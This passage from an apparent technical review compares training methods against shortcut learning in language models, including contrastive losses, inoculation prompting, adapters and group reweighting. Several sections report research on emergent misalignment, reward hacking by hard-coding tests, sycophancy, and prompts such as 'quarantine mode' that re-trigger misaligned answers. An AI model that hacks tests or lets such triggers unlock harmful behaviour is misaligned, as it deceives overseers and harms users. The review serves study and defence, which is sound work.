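Adding the instruction only at test time didn't help either. Fine-tuning had already taught the model a way of producing the answer, and the new instruction rarely changed it. Naming the number both in training and at test raised the average to 73%. This result, from a larger model and a different task, supports the feature-strength study's finding on explicit prompting. But even with the prompt kept at test time, more than a quarter of the answers were still wrong.

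### Contrastive Prior Steering

To make the effect last, Gao and colleagues changed the loss. Their method, Contrastive Prior Steering, presents each training example in three versions that share the same correct answer. One has no instruction about which number to use, one has the right instruction and one has the wrong instruction, which names the shortcut. The loss is

*L*₀ + λ(*L*₊ − γ*L*₋)

where *L*₀, *L*₊ and *L*₋ are the ordinary fine-tuning losses for the three versions, in that order. Each is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. The constant λ sets the influence of the two instructed versions, and γ, usually 0.1, sets the influence of the wrong instruction.

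Because of the minus sign, training makes the correct answer less probable under the wrong instruction. Suppose the model gives 17 a probability of 90% in all three versions. Each loss is then about 0.105, and with λ = 1 the total is 0.105 + 0.105 − 0.0105, or about 0.20. If the probability under the wrong instruction drops to 1%, *L*₋ rises to about 4.6 and the total falls to about −0.25. The model can therefore lower the loss by answering differently under the two instructions, even though the examples don't distinguish the rules.

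For the numbers 15 and 19, the two possible operations would work out like this if the model obeys the instruction about which number to use:

| Operation the model has learned | Right instruction (use 15) | Wrong instruction (use 19) |
|---|---|---|
| Add 2 | 17 | 21 |
| Subtract 2 | 13 | 17 |

Only "add 2" gives 17 under the right instruction and a different answer under the wrong one, so the loss favours it. When there is no instruction, a model that has learned only to add 2 must apply it to the first number to get 17. This plausibly explains why the effect lasts, but it isn't established. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully explain why the extra losses improve answers without an instruction.

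The method worked very well on this task. With no instruction at test, accuracy was 96.3% for the first number, 100% for the second, 96.8% for the Chinese numeral and 97.4% for the English word. Gao and colleagues also tested several variants that help to identify the cause. The averages below cover the same four descriptions, again with no instruction at test:

| Training method | Average accuracy |
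|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 50% |
| Right instruction on every example | 50% |
| *L*₀ and *L*₋ only | 69% |
| *L*₀ and *L*₊ only | 75% |
| All three versions, with a plus sign before γ*L*₋ | 76% |
| One instruction that names both rules and says which to follow | 77% |
| Contrastive Prior Steering | 98% |

Changing only the sign before γ*L*₋ raised the average from 76% to 98%, so the benefit doesn't come merely from training on more versions of each example. The variant without *L*₋, which uses only the right instruction and ordinary training, averaged 75%, compared with 50% when every example carried that instruction. Training on each example both with and without the instruction may help the model carry the named rule over to prompts that lack it. The gain was uneven, with 91.6% for the second number but only 64.7% for the first, about the same as plain fine-tuning.

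After one pass through the 200 examples, Contrastive Prior Steering had already reached 94.5% for the first number, while plain fine-tuning was at 1.5% and training with the right instruction at 2.5%. Gao and colleagues also examined the gradient, the direction in which training changes the weights. They measured its similarity to the gradient that would teach the right rule from unambiguous examples, then subtracted its similarity to the corresponding gradient for the wrong rule. After that first pass, the result was 0.97 for their method, 0.19 for training with the right instruction and −0.28 for plain fine-tuning.

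Subtracting *L*₋ is risky because it has no upper limit, so training could in principle keep lowering the total loss by making the model ever worse under the wrong instruction. Gao and colleagues kept γ small and capped the size of each update, and they saw no runs diverge. A version of the loss with a bounded extra term was safer in theory but averaged only 64.5%.

The method also teaches the model something false, because 17 is the correct answer in the training examples even under the wrong instruction (19 − 2 = 17). Training the model to avoid that answer makes sense only if nobody will ever want it to use the second number. Focus Instruction Tuning is better for developers who want to choose between the features later.

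The near-perfect scores depend partly on the arithmetic being simple. In a harder version, the rules were to double the first number and add 5, or to triple the second and subtract 2. The model trained with Contrastive Prior Steering followed the intended rule in 61.6% of test cases, compared with 10.5% for plain fine-tuning. Rewording the instructions for the simpler task mattered less, with three rewordings averaging between 89.9% and 95.3%.

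### Diagnosis, inference and toxicity

Results were much more modest on language tasks. In the medical task, where the shortcut is an early suggested diagnosis, the right instruction was to treat the suggestion as a hypothesis and not as clinical evidence, and the wrong one was to treat it as strong evidence. Gao and colleagues removed all instructions at test and measured accuracy on 500 cases:

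| Training method | No suggestion | Misleading suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 65.8% | 37.0% |
| Right instruction on every example | 64.0% | 43.7% |
| One instruction that names both rules | 58.7% | 20.7% |
| All three versions, all with a plus sign | 68.1% | 40.9% |
| Contrastive Prior Steering | 68.2% | 45.2% |

Contrastive Prior Steering had the highest accuracy in both columns, but it was still wrong on 54.8% of the cases with a misleading suggestion. Accuracy was 23 points higher on the same clinical evidence without the suggestion, so the model clearly still used the shortcut.

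Simply naming the right rule did almost as well here as Contrastive Prior Steering. It raised accuracy under misleading suggestions by 6.7 points, which left it 1.5 points behind, or about eight cases out of 500. In the arithmetic task, by contrast, naming had no lasting effect on average. The difference may arise because the medical training data weren't fully confounded. Half of the 200 training cases had no suggestion, and about 30 had a wrong one. An instruction that agrees with some of the examples could be easier to retain than one that the examples neither support nor contradict.

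The instruction that names both rules is a warning against generalising from the arithmetic task. It averaged 77% there, but on diagnosis it reduced accuracy under misleading suggestions from 37.0% to 20.7%. Mentioning a shortcut in order to forbid it can apparently make the problem worse, though Gao and colleagues don't establish why. (Inoculation prompting goes further and asks for the shortcut during training, so that the model uses it less when nobody asks.)

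They also tested word overlap, the shortcut that BERT had followed when judging implication. They fine-tuned two models on 1,000 sentence pairs and tested them on HANS, a dataset designed to expose it. On its conflict cases, where the words overlap but the implication fails, accuracy was:

| Model | Plain fine-tuning | Right instruction in training | Contrastive Prior Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
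| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.2% | 42.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 45.1% | 43.4% | 50.3% |

The models still accepted about half of the false implications, even after training that named the shortcut as something to avoid. Every hint about word overlap also failed in the GPT-3 experiments, although those hints were meant to get the model to use it.

The largest gains on real text came in detecting toxic comments that mention gender. Gao and colleagues measured performance with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and averages the F1 scores of the two classes. A class's F1 combines the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct with the share of actual cases it finds. Contrastive Prior Steering raised macro F1 over plain fine-tuning, from 0.761 to 0.864 for Llama and from 0.707 to 0.817 for Qwen. Adding only the right instruction during training lowered it slightly for both models.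 With a tenth of the training data, about 1,900 comments, Contrastive Prior Steering scored 0.767 with Llama, slightly better than plain fine-tuning on the full dataset.

It is less clear that the models stopped using gender words as a shortcut. The right instruction told the model not to rely on such words, but it also told it to catch all toxic content, and F1 for toxic comments rose from 0.591 to 0.773 in Llama. Macro F1 was 0.852 with a much shorter pair of instructions, one saying only that insulting or attacking people is toxic and the other only that it isn't. Neither mentioned gender, so most of the gain may come from a clearer idea of what toxicity is. The scores also cover all the comments in each gender group, but testing for the shortcut would require separate scores for the conflict cases, such as harmless comments that mention women.

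Contrastive Prior Steering is thus the only one of these methods with strong evidence of a lasting effect on fully confounded data, and that evidence comes from simple arithmetic. Unlike explicit prompting, it also requires the developer to know the shortcut well enough to describe it. For a monitor, the developer can leave the naming prompt in place, so the effect doesn't have to last without it, but even this needs testing. When Gao and colleagues kept the right instruction at test after contrastive training, accuracy rose from 96.3% to 99.5% for "the first parameter" but fell from 96.8% to 86.3% for "the Chinese parameter", although both phrases refer to the same number.

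## Why can asking for the shortcut during training reduce reliance on it?

Inoculation prompting is the opposite of explicit prompting. The developer adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to every training prompt, fine-tunes the model, and leaves the request out when the model is in use. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) and Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) developed the method independently, in papers both called *Inoculation Prompting*.

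For the Spanish-code task, the developer would add a sentence such as "Spanish passages get the label X" to each training prompt, leaving the thousand passages and their labels unchanged. After training, the prompt would only ask for X or Y. The model still learns to give the correct label when the prompt includes the added sentence, whereas Contrastive Prior Steering makes that label less probable when the prompt names the shortcut.

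Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions that were always in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model did both, even on unrelated questions. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish" and the test prompts didn't, the model almost never answered in Spanish but still often used capitals. When the training prompts asked for capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

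### Less for the weights to learn

According to both groups, asking for the shortcut reduces reliance on it because the request makes the labels of confounded examples more probable from the start, so training changes the weights less. A prompt that names the intended feature has the same effect on training.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) puts this in a formula. Let π be the untrained model's probability for an answer *y* to an input *x*. The request then accounts for

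*A* = log π(*y* | *x*, with the request) − log π(*y* | *x*, without it)

If the training data give *y* a probability of *q*, ordinary fine-tuning has to close a gap of log *q* − log π(*y* | *x*, without the request). Including the request reduces this gap by *A*. For example, suppose a restaurant review has the label 4, and the data give that label a probability of 90%. If the model gives it 40% without the request, the gap is log(0.9/0.4), or 0.81 nats. If the request raises the model's probability to 80%, the gap shrinks to 0.12 nats.

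A smaller gap doesn't by itself favour the intended feature. In the Spanish-code task, a model that obeyed the request perfectly would already give every training label, so training wouldn't teach it about code either. According to a 2026 study of conditionalization that repeated several inoculation experiments, such a prompt can stop nearly all learning and still look like a success, because the unwanted behaviour doesn't appear. For inoculation to work, the training data must contain something the shortcut can't explain, such as the capital letters in the experiment that requested Spanish.

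Tan and colleagues tested the explanation in several ways. In one test, they tracked the probability that the model assigned to certain answers under a neutral prompt during training. When the training prompts asked for Spanish, capitalised English answers quickly became very probable, while Spanish answers without capitals soon stopped becoming more probable. In another test, they trained models on insecure code, which can make a model behave harmfully in unrelated conversations, a side effect called emergent misalignment. A prompt that described the errors in the code reduced this misalignment, but a similarly worded prompt without that description didn't.

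Tan and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B to write in capitals after "You are Alice" and in Spanish after "You are Bob", then fine-tuned it on capitalised Spanish with one of those two prompts. "You are Bob" reduced the model's learned tendency to write in Spanish about as much as a direct request for Spanish did, although it had no such effect before the model learned the association. This is fairly direct evidence that a prompt works through what the model already associates with it. But "You are Alice" was clearly weaker than a direct request for capitals, and they don't know why.

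### Restaurant reviews that mention ambiance

Wichers and colleagues ran the test closest to the confounded classifiers in earlier sections. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, every review that mentioned ambiance had a score of 3 or 4, and every other review had a score of 0, 1 or 2. Each prompt listed the review's topics, such as food or ambiance, which made the shortcut easier to find. The test data reversed the relation, so reviews that mentioned ambiance had the lower scores.

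In the training data, ambiance perfectly predicts whether a score is high or low, but the model still has to judge sentiment to tell a 3 from a 4. A model could fit this data by using ambiance to choose the range and sentiment to choose the score within it. If the test set exactly reversed the link between ambiance and range, that model would get every test review wrong.

Wichers and colleagues compared six inoculation prompts with two sentences about the wrong topic and a prompt with no added sentence:

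| Sentence added in training (paraphrased) | Result on reversed reviews |
|---|---|
| Reviews in the ambiance category score higher | Best of the six |
| Reviews with ambiance among their categories score higher | Better than "about ambiance" |
| Reviews about ambiance score higher | Worse than naming the category |
| Ambiance reviews score 3 or 4, others 0, 1 or 2 | Slightly worse than the general statement |
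| Give reviews with the review category ambiance a higher score | Worse than stating the correlation |
| Give reviews in the ambiance category a higher score | Worst of the six |
| Reviews in the food category score higher | Much worse than the correct descriptions |
| Reviews in the shoe size category score higher | Much worse than the correct descriptions |

Average accuracy ranged from roughly 50% to 70% across the nine training prompts. The best inoculation prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut, relative to a model trained on data without the correlation. Each result is an average over at least ten training runs.

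After ordinary fine-tuning, telling the model at test time that scores run from 0 to 4 regardless of category made only a small difference. Even the worst inoculation prompt did substantially better. In the arithmetic experiments, too, an instruction added only at test time rarely changed the model's answers.

In a second version, food was the shortcut and the prompts didn't list the topics. Inoculation again did significantly better than the alternatives, so it doesn't depend on labelling the shortcut in every prompt. It also didn't significantly reduce accuracy on data without the correlation, so a developer who wrongly suspects a shortcut may lose little by inoculating against it.

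### Which request works best?

If inoculation works by making the training labels less surprising, the best prompt should be the one that already makes the model use the shortcut before fine-tuning. To test this, Wichers and colleagues took the model before fine-tuning and, for each candidate prompt, measured its accuracy on reviews where ambiance went with high scores and subtracted its accuracy on reviews where ambiance went with low scores. The difference ranged from about 0 to 25 percentage points, and its correlation with accuracy after inoculation was 0.90.

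That suggests choosing a prompt by testing candidates on the model before fine-tuning, which takes far less compute than fine-tuning with each one. However, three of the nine points come from the neutral prompt and the two prompts about the wrong topic, which should all score low on both measures. The correlation may therefore mainly show that relevant prompts beat irrelevant ones, and be less useful for choosing among the six relevant prompts. In three other tasks, the correlation was between 0.57 and 0.69.

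The rule failed for Qwen 2 7B base, a model without instruction tuning. The training data consisted of programs that passed one visible test by hard-coding its answer. Before this training, none of the four inoculation prompts made the model hard-code anything, so someone following the rule would have had no reason to use them. Yet all four worked better than asking for a general solution at test time. With two of them, the model wrote correct programs more often than it had before training, although every training example was a hack.

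Wichers and colleagues attribute the failure to the base model's poor instruction following. That explains why the rule couldn't rank the prompts, but not why the prompts worked, since a request that the model ignores can't make the training answers more probable, at least not at the start. The model may have learned part of the prompt's meaning early in training, by associating the request with hard-coding. Training would then have pushed it less toward hard-coding in general.

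The wording also determines which behaviour the model avoids. In another task, Wichers and colleagues trained Gemma 2B on maths problems in which the user had always proposed the right answer, so agreeing with the user and checking the answer gave the same result. Most prompts that told the model to treat the user's answer as correct made the model less likely to accept wrong answers later. Prompts that asked for praise reduced only the praise. Even changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made the method much less effective.

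### Has the model dropped the shortcut?

An inoculated model may have learned when to use the shortcut instead of learning to avoid it. Good results under an ordinary test prompt can't rule this out, because that prompt differs from the one used in training. In the restaurant experiment, Wichers and colleagues restored the sentence about ambiance to the test prompt, and the inoculated model relied on ambiance more than an ordinary fine-tuned model did with the same sentence. This didn't happen in every task. Inoculation made two of the six models they tested more willing to follow requests for the unwanted behaviour.

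Any fixed sentence in the training prompts can become a cue for everything the model learns alongside it, including the wanted behaviour. In several of the conditionalization study's experiments, training with even irrelevant sentences weakened traits when the test prompt left those sentences out. Training with many rephrasings of the inoculation prompt often restored the wanted trait, but usually brought back some of the unwanted one too. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) similarly found that inoculation protects better when training draws on a smaller set of prompts. So part of inoculation's benefit may come from the model recognising a few fixed sentences.

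The change of prompt can't explain the whole effect. If any change were enough, the sentences about food and shoe size should have worked about as well as the ones about ambiance. The experiments fit a mixture of the two processes better, and the balance seems to vary from task to task.

Later work shows how easily the unwanted behaviour can return. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, trained models on harmful advice under a prompt that described the model as malicious and evil. A 7-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time when tested without such a prompt and 48.1% of the time when tested with the training prompt. That prompt is an open request for bad behaviour, so the increase is less troubling than the smaller ones under prompts that were only requests for risky advice or unusual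 tips.

A trigger doesn't have to be worded like the training prompt. Tan and colleagues found that "You write secure code" could bring out misalignment in a model they had inoculated while training it on insecure code. Kwon and colleagues found that the activations a prompt produces are a better predictor of whether it will act as a trigger than its text is. Developers therefore can't find every trigger by searching for prompts with wording similar to the training prompt's.

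A monitor that always receives the same neutral prompt may never encounter a trigger, but users of a chat assistant will sometimes type text that resembles the training prompt in unexpected ways.

### Attempts to remove the trigger

One response is to put the unwanted behaviour in a component the developer can delete. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) replace the request with a LoRA adapter. They first train this adapter on examples that show only the unwanted trait. They then train a second adapter on the mixed data, with the first attached and frozen so that it supplies the unwanted trait. After training, they discard the first adapter and keep the second.

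Since the first adapter is absent when the model is in use, no prompt can reactivate it. Riché and colleagues tested this in three experiments where ordinary inoculation had created unexpected triggers, such as a prompt stating that the model is *not* malicious. They detected no such triggers with the basic adapter method. An automated search for harmful prompts also found no new triggers, though this is weak evidence that none exist.

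Adapters can also work when the model can't produce the shortcut on request. Riché and colleagues trained a model on French answers encoded with a letter-shifting cipher, which the model couldn't use when instructed to. They wanted it to learn French without the cipher. Ordinary inoculation didn't stop the model from learning the cipher. With an adapter, it learned some French without reliably learning the cipher, even though the training data contained no unencoded French.

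Across nine experiments, adapters balanced keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one better than the other methods did. But the uncertainty is large, and the basic adapter kept less of the wanted trait than ordinary inoculation did. Two variants that adjust the adapter's strength kept more of that trait but allowed some triggers to return.

The adapter also needs data that a fully confounded dataset doesn't contain. For the Spanish-code task, a developer with Spanish prose could train the adapter to label it X and English prose Y, but could instead label the Spanish prose Y and use it as a counterexample. Adapters seem more useful for traits such as sycophancy, where the developer can take examples from another source. In most experiments that compared them, examples from another source worked about as well as closely matched ones.

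A different approach is to prepare the model before fine-tuning. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, added a new token to the vocabulary of a 120-billion-parameter model. They trained the model on documents describing AI systems that behave badly in a "quarantine" mode marked by this token and normally elsewhere. Then they fine-tuned it on risky advice, with the token in the system prompt, and tested it without the token:

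| Model and test prompt | Misaligned answers on similar questions | Misaligned answers on broader tests |
|---|---|---|
| No special documents, ordinary prompt | 49% | 41% |
| Special documents, ordinary prompt | 21% | 17% |
| Special documents, "sandbox mode" | 38% | 27% |
| Special documents, "simulation mode" | 43% | 33% |
| Special documents, "quarantine mode" | 51% | 37% |

The last three prompts use ordinary words instead of the new token, but they undid much or all of the improvement. The same words had no effect before the model was fine-tuned on risky advice. Using an invented token therefore doesn't ensure that only the developer can trigger the behaviour.

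The method also did no better than ordinary inoculation prompting, which led to less misalignment on similar questions and about the same amount on the broader tests. The method was ineffective in a 30-billion-parameter model and had mixed results in one with 550 billion. Using more documents didn't reliably help, and results got worse when O'Brien and colleagues used 1.8 billion tokens of documents instead of 300 million.

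One of their controls supports the conditional explanation. On the broader tests, documents in which the special mode had only a harmless effect, such as making a model talk about baking, still reduced misalignment by about 13 percentage points, compared with about 20 for documents about unsafe behaviour. Much of the effect on those tests may come from simply having a marked context. The content mattered more on similar questions, where the harmless documents reduced misalignment by about 9 points and those about unsafe behaviour by about 32.

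*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) instead trains the label itself to produce an internal state that ordinary text doesn't. None of 1,040 typed prompts brought a Qwen model to that state. The method worked well against reward hacks, but typed descriptions of hard-coding still brought the behaviour back in two models. It failed on the maths task in which the user is always right, where models trained with it agreed with wrong answers more often than models trained with a competing inoculation method.

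*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) keeps the written request but adds it only to training examples that contain the unwanted trait. The clean examples get neutral or unrelated sentences, or sentences that negate the request. This trains the model not to show the trait when given these other prompts. As with adapters, the method requires examples that separate the unwanted trait from the intended one.

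### Why naming either feature can help

Explicit prompting names the intended feature and inoculation names the shortcut, so it may seem that they can't both be right. The difference is what happens to the prompt after training. Whatever the prompt already accounts for, the weights have less need to learn, and the behaviour tends to stay tied to the prompt. For the Spanish-code task, this suggests four outcomes:

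| Named in training | Named in use | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Code | The model classifies by code because the prompt asks for it |
| Code | Neither | The benefit may disappear |
| Language | Neither | The model relies less on language |
| Language | Language | The model classifies by language |

The first row is explicit prompting, the third is inoculation, and the second is an easy mistake for a developer to make. If capitals had been the intended trait in Tan and colleagues' experiment, asking for them in the training prompt would have been the wrong choice, because the model almost stopped using capitals once the prompt was removed.

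The arithmetic experiments by Gao and colleagues only partly fit this account. When the instruction was present only in training, naming the first number made the model use that number less at test, as the account predicts, but naming the second number made the model use the second more. The instruction didn't give the operation, so it wasn't enough to produce the right answer, which left more for the model to learn in its weights. This may explain the exception, but no experiment has tested it.

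A developer can combine the two methods by asking for the shortcut in training and discouraging it at test. Wichers and colleagues did this with the restaurant reviews, using the instruction that scores run from 0 to 4 regardless of category. Accuracy improved slightly with most training prompts. For a monitor, naming the intended feature throughout is usually simpler because the developer doesn't have to know the shortcut. Inoculation is more useful for a chat assistant, but unexpected triggers are also most likely there.

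## How strong must the intended signal be, and how many counterexamples are needed?

Besides prompting, a developer can change the training passages, either by making the intended feature more pronounced or by adding counterexamples to the shortcut.

### Making the feature more intense

To test intensity, which is how pronounced a feature is within each text, the feature-strength researchers produced lying passages in which every sentence was a dramatic falsehood. One explains that clockwork engines under the Atlantic cause the tides and that the Mediterranean rises six kilometres every Tuesday. They could intensify 33 of the 37 features this way, but a feature like all capitals has no stronger version. In each contest, they intensified the feature that was losing:

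| | Probe | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift toward the intensified feature | 0.22 nats | 3.7 nats |
| Average shift when the other feature was far ahead | | 2.2 nats |
| Average shift in near-ties | | 6.7 nats |
| Contests that changed winner | 1 of 663 | 58% of near-ties |

Suppose a fine-tuned model narrowly favors formality over hedging, by 3 nats, so it assigns the formality label a probability of 95%. If intensifying the hedging shifts the margin by 6.7 nats, the model favors hedging by 3.7 nats and assigns its label a probability of 98%. The average shift in a probe, 0.22 nats, would leave formality ahead by 2.78 nats, with a probability of 94%.

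Intensity has little effect when one feature is well ahead, as a contest between emotional tone and lying shows. The classifier labelled an accurate but emotional passage about the skeleton as emotional by 10.4 nats. It labelled an unemotional passage about tides, with a lie in every sentence, as unemotional by 5.6 nats. The average margin in favour of tone was 8 nats, or odds of about 3,000 to 1. In fine-tuning contests with margins of 10 to 30 nats, the winning feature did not change.

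The 58% figure may overstate the effect of intensity. When features are nearly tied, retraining on the same data can also change which one the model learns, so some of the losing features might have won a second run without a change in intensity.

The small shift for probes is less surprising given that a probe's preference depends on squared activation differences. A feature that starts out tiny can grow a lot and still be small. If lying contributes 0.002 nats, making its activation difference ten times longer multiplies that by 100, which is still only 0.2 nats.

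A more intense signal has another drawback for a safety monitor. A model trained on passages full of absurd lies might learn to detect absurdity, which would be another shortcut. In real use, a deceptive answer may contain one false sentence among many true ones, so this model could miss it.

### Number or share?

The researchers also added counterexamples from both conflict cells. They found that the number of counterexamples mattered, not their share of the training set, for both probes and fine-tuning. If so, 50 counterexamples among 10,000 passages should help about as much as 50 among 1,000, and a developer would have no reason to throw away confounded data just to raise the share.

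For fine-tuning, a plausible explanation is that an example's loss gradient shrinks as the model assigns more probability to the correct label. Once the model gives confounded passages their correct labels with 99.9% probability, each passage contributes a gradient of only 0.001 in magnitude on the correct label's logit. A counterexample that the model gets wrong with the same confidence contributes 0.999, as much as 999 confounded passages together. Adding more confounded passages therefore dilutes the counterexample's effect very little.

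The result is harder to explain for probes. Return to the probe that subtracts one class average from the other, with **a** = (3, 0) for language and **b** = (1, 2) for code. If a share *f* of each class consists of counterexamples, the weights become

(1 − 2*f*)**a** + **b**

At *f* = 0, Spanish prose scores 2 and the probe wrongly labels it as code. The score reaches zero only at *f* = 1/3, where the weights are (2, 2), so a third of the passages would have to be counterexamples, however large the training set is.

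Logistic regression with a very light penalty behaves differently. In the earlier example, the intended feature moved the first coordinate and the shortcut moved the second. Adding a single counterexample at (1, −3) changes the smallest weights that fit the data from (0.1, 0.3) to (1, 0), so the shortcut gets no weight. Adding a million more confounded passages at the old positions wouldn't change the weights back.

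The study's probes had a heavy penalty, so they should resemble the first case, where share matters. One possible reason they didn't is that logistic regression software often sums the loss over all examples but keeps the penalty fixed, so the penalty has less influence as the training set grows.

The share of counterexamples needed depends on the task. In Lovering and colleagues' experiments, 0.1% was enough for one easy feature, while a large share failed for a difficult one. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) reports that 5% can be far too little. The team fine-tuned six language models to tell attorneys from paralegals in short biographies, where the person's gender matched the occupation 95% of the time. On test data with the reverse correlation, the average AUC was 0.378, which is worse than guessing.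 Models trained on balanced data reached 0.945.

In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, accuracy often fell when the share of examples with a spurious pattern rose from 10% to 90%, but arithmetic accuracy with DPO and KTO stayed about the same or rose slightly. Even at 90%, a tenth of the examples lacked the pattern, and that may have been a large enough number of counterexamples for the models to learn the intended feature.

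### Filling one of the two missing cells

Sometimes a developer can find only one kind of counterexample. Spanish prose is easy to collect, for instance, but English code might be unavailable for some reason. The feature-strength researchers tested this case by training on three cells and holding out the fourth:

| | Spanish | English |
|---|---|---|
| **Code** | training, label X | held out |
| **Prose** | training, label Y | training, label Y |

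Adding the third cell moved nearly all of the 663 pairs toward the intended feature, by 10 to 20 nats. The classifier then labelled the fourth cell correctly in 69% of cases. It failed systematically when the shortcut had been stronger than the intended feature by more than about 12.7 nats. Most failures involved safety behaviours such as lying. The third cell had almost no effect when the shortcut was a transformation of the whole text, such as leetspeak.

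Three cells still don't determine the rule. A classifier that outputs X for all code fits them, but so does one that outputs X only for code in Spanish, and that one misclassifies code in English.

A linear classifier shows how the strength of the shortcut comes in. If the effects of language and code on the activations add up, the average scores of the four cells obey

English code = Spanish code + English prose − Spanish prose

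Here are two classifiers with invented scores, where a positive score means X:

| Spanish code | English prose | Spanish prose | English code |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | −5 | −5 | +5 |
| +1 | −9 | −1 | −7 |

Both models are right on all three training cells. The first ignores language and classifies English code correctly, even though English code was not in its training data. The second still relies mostly on language, with just enough weight on code to separate the two kinds of Spanish passage, and it confidently labels English code as Y. The second outcome becomes more likely as the shortcut gets stronger.

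In Cruz and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, too, success on the kind of counterexample added in training didn't reliably carry over to the other kind. A developer should therefore not judge the result by accuracy on the added kind. If both kinds are available, even in small numbers, it makes sense to train on both.

### Giving counterexamples more weight

Rare counterexamples have little influence on the average loss. On the earlier training set of 950 confounded passages and 50 counterexamples, a model that relies on language might have a loss of 0.05 on the confounded passages and 3 on the counterexamples, for an average of only about 0.2.

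The standard remedy is to divide the training data into groups, one for each combination of label and shortcut, and give the small groups more weight. The simplest version weights each group by the inverse of its size, so that each counterexample here counts 19 times as much as a confounded passage. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

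min_θ max_*g* *L*_*g*(θ)

where θ stands for the model's weights and *L*_*g* is the average loss in group *g*. In the example, the quantity to minimise is 3 instead of 0.2.

In practice, the algorithm gives each group a weight *q*_*g* and, after each batch of examples, updates it by

*q*_*g* ← *q*_*g* · exp(η *L*_*g*)

It then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The constant η is small; *Not Safe for All* (2026) uses 0.01 for a text classifier trained on several dialects. At that value, if all four groups start at 25% and the loss stays at 3 in the two conflict cells and 0.05 in the other two groups, the weight of each conflict cell rises to about 47.5% after 100 updates. In real training, the losses in the conflict cells should fall as their weights rise.

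Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, showed that the method fails if training goes on for too long. They tested it on photographs of birds, on faces where gender was the shortcut for hair colour, and on BERT judging implication, where negation words were the shortcut. Accuracy in the worst group was:

| Task | Size of smallest group | Ordinary training | Group DRO, long training | Group DRO, stopped early |
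|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 56 of 4,795 | 60.0% | 76.9% | 86.0% |
| Faces | 1,387 of 162,770 | 41.1% | 41.1% | 88.3% |
| Implication | 1,521 of 206,175 | 65.7% | 66.4% | 77.7% |

With long training, a large network can memorise the rare examples while using the shortcut for everything else. BERT was 99% to 99.9% accurate on its worst group in training, so group DRO had almost no loss left to reduce. Stopping early helped group DRO because BERT hadn't yet memorised the rare examples, but it did not help ordinary training, whose worst-group accuracy stayed at 66.0% on the implication task. Weighting examples by inverse group size did no better, at 64.8%.

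Sagawa and colleagues also tried adding *C*/√*n*_*g* to each group's loss, where *n*_*g* is the number of examples in the group and *C* is a constant. The term compensates for the model's tendency to memorise small groups, and it depends on the number of examples in a group rather than its share of the training data. On the bird photographs, with a heavy penalty on large weights, it raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

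Group DRO doesn't always improve newer language models. In *STaR-DRO*, Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026) trained four Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters to annotate messages between patients and clinicians. Standard group DRO lowered the F1 score for the main labels by an average of 1.91 points in the three smaller models, compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Their version smooths each group's loss over time and gives extra weight only to groups that stay difficult, without reducing the weight of the others. It raised the average label F1 by 1.08 points over ordinary fine-tuning. But the groups in this task were categories of label, so the study shows that group weighting can lower performance but doesn't test how well it works against a shortcut.

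The best way to use labelled counterexamples also depends on the task. In *UNMASK* (2026), retraining only BERT's last layer reached 71.8% in the worst group on toxic comments, compared with 64.7% for a group-weighting method. On the implication task, where the shortcut was word overlap, the group-weighting method did best.

Standard group DRO also requires a group label for every training example, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out. A language detector can supply the labels for the Spanish code, but somebody has to judge every conversation to label the users who seek validation. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) reports higher worst-group accuracy than group DRO with fewer group labels. But no weighting scheme helps with fully confounded data, because the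 counterexample groups have no examples to weight.

### Choosing which passages to label

A developer may have a large pool of unlabelled text that contains some conflict cases. If the shortcut is known, the developer can simply search the pool for Spanish passages and label those without code. If it isn't, active learning may help. In this method, the model selects examples for a person to label, usually those it predicts with the least confidence.

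*Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) tested this on the bird photographs. The model selected birds on misleading backgrounds for labeling far more often than chance, without any indication that backgrounds mattered. It matched the accuracy of random selection with only a fifth as many labels. Image models without pretraining gained nothing or got worse.

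The evidence for text is much weaker. RoBERTa, a pretrained language model from 2019, learned to predict star ratings from product reviews with 1.3 times fewer labels. Accuracy rose by about one percentage point on average and by 2.5 points for the tenth of reviewers whose ratings it predicted least accurately. The task tested the model on new reviewers but had no planted shortcut, so the result doesn't show that a language model would find conflict cases.

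A model trained on confounded data may be confidently wrong about conflict cases and never flag them as uncertain. This might not matter for a probe. In the example with weights of (4, 2), Spanish code scores 10 and Spanish prose scores 2. The probe gets the prose wrong, but with a lower score, so a search for the least certain passages would find it first. A fine-tuned model might be nearly certain about everything, which would make this ordering less reliable.

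### When no counterexample turns up

A developer who can't find counterexamples can often make them. For example, they could translate the comments and names in a Spanish program into English and keep the label X. For the sycophancy detector, they could remove the requests for approval from the user's messages and leave the sycophantic reply unchanged. Matton and colleagues call this counterfactual data augmentation.

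The edits can leave traces, such as phrases that a translation model tends to use, and these could become a new shortcut. Editing equal numbers of passages from both classes is safer, because the traces then don't predict the label. The developer should also test on natural conflict cases if any turn up.

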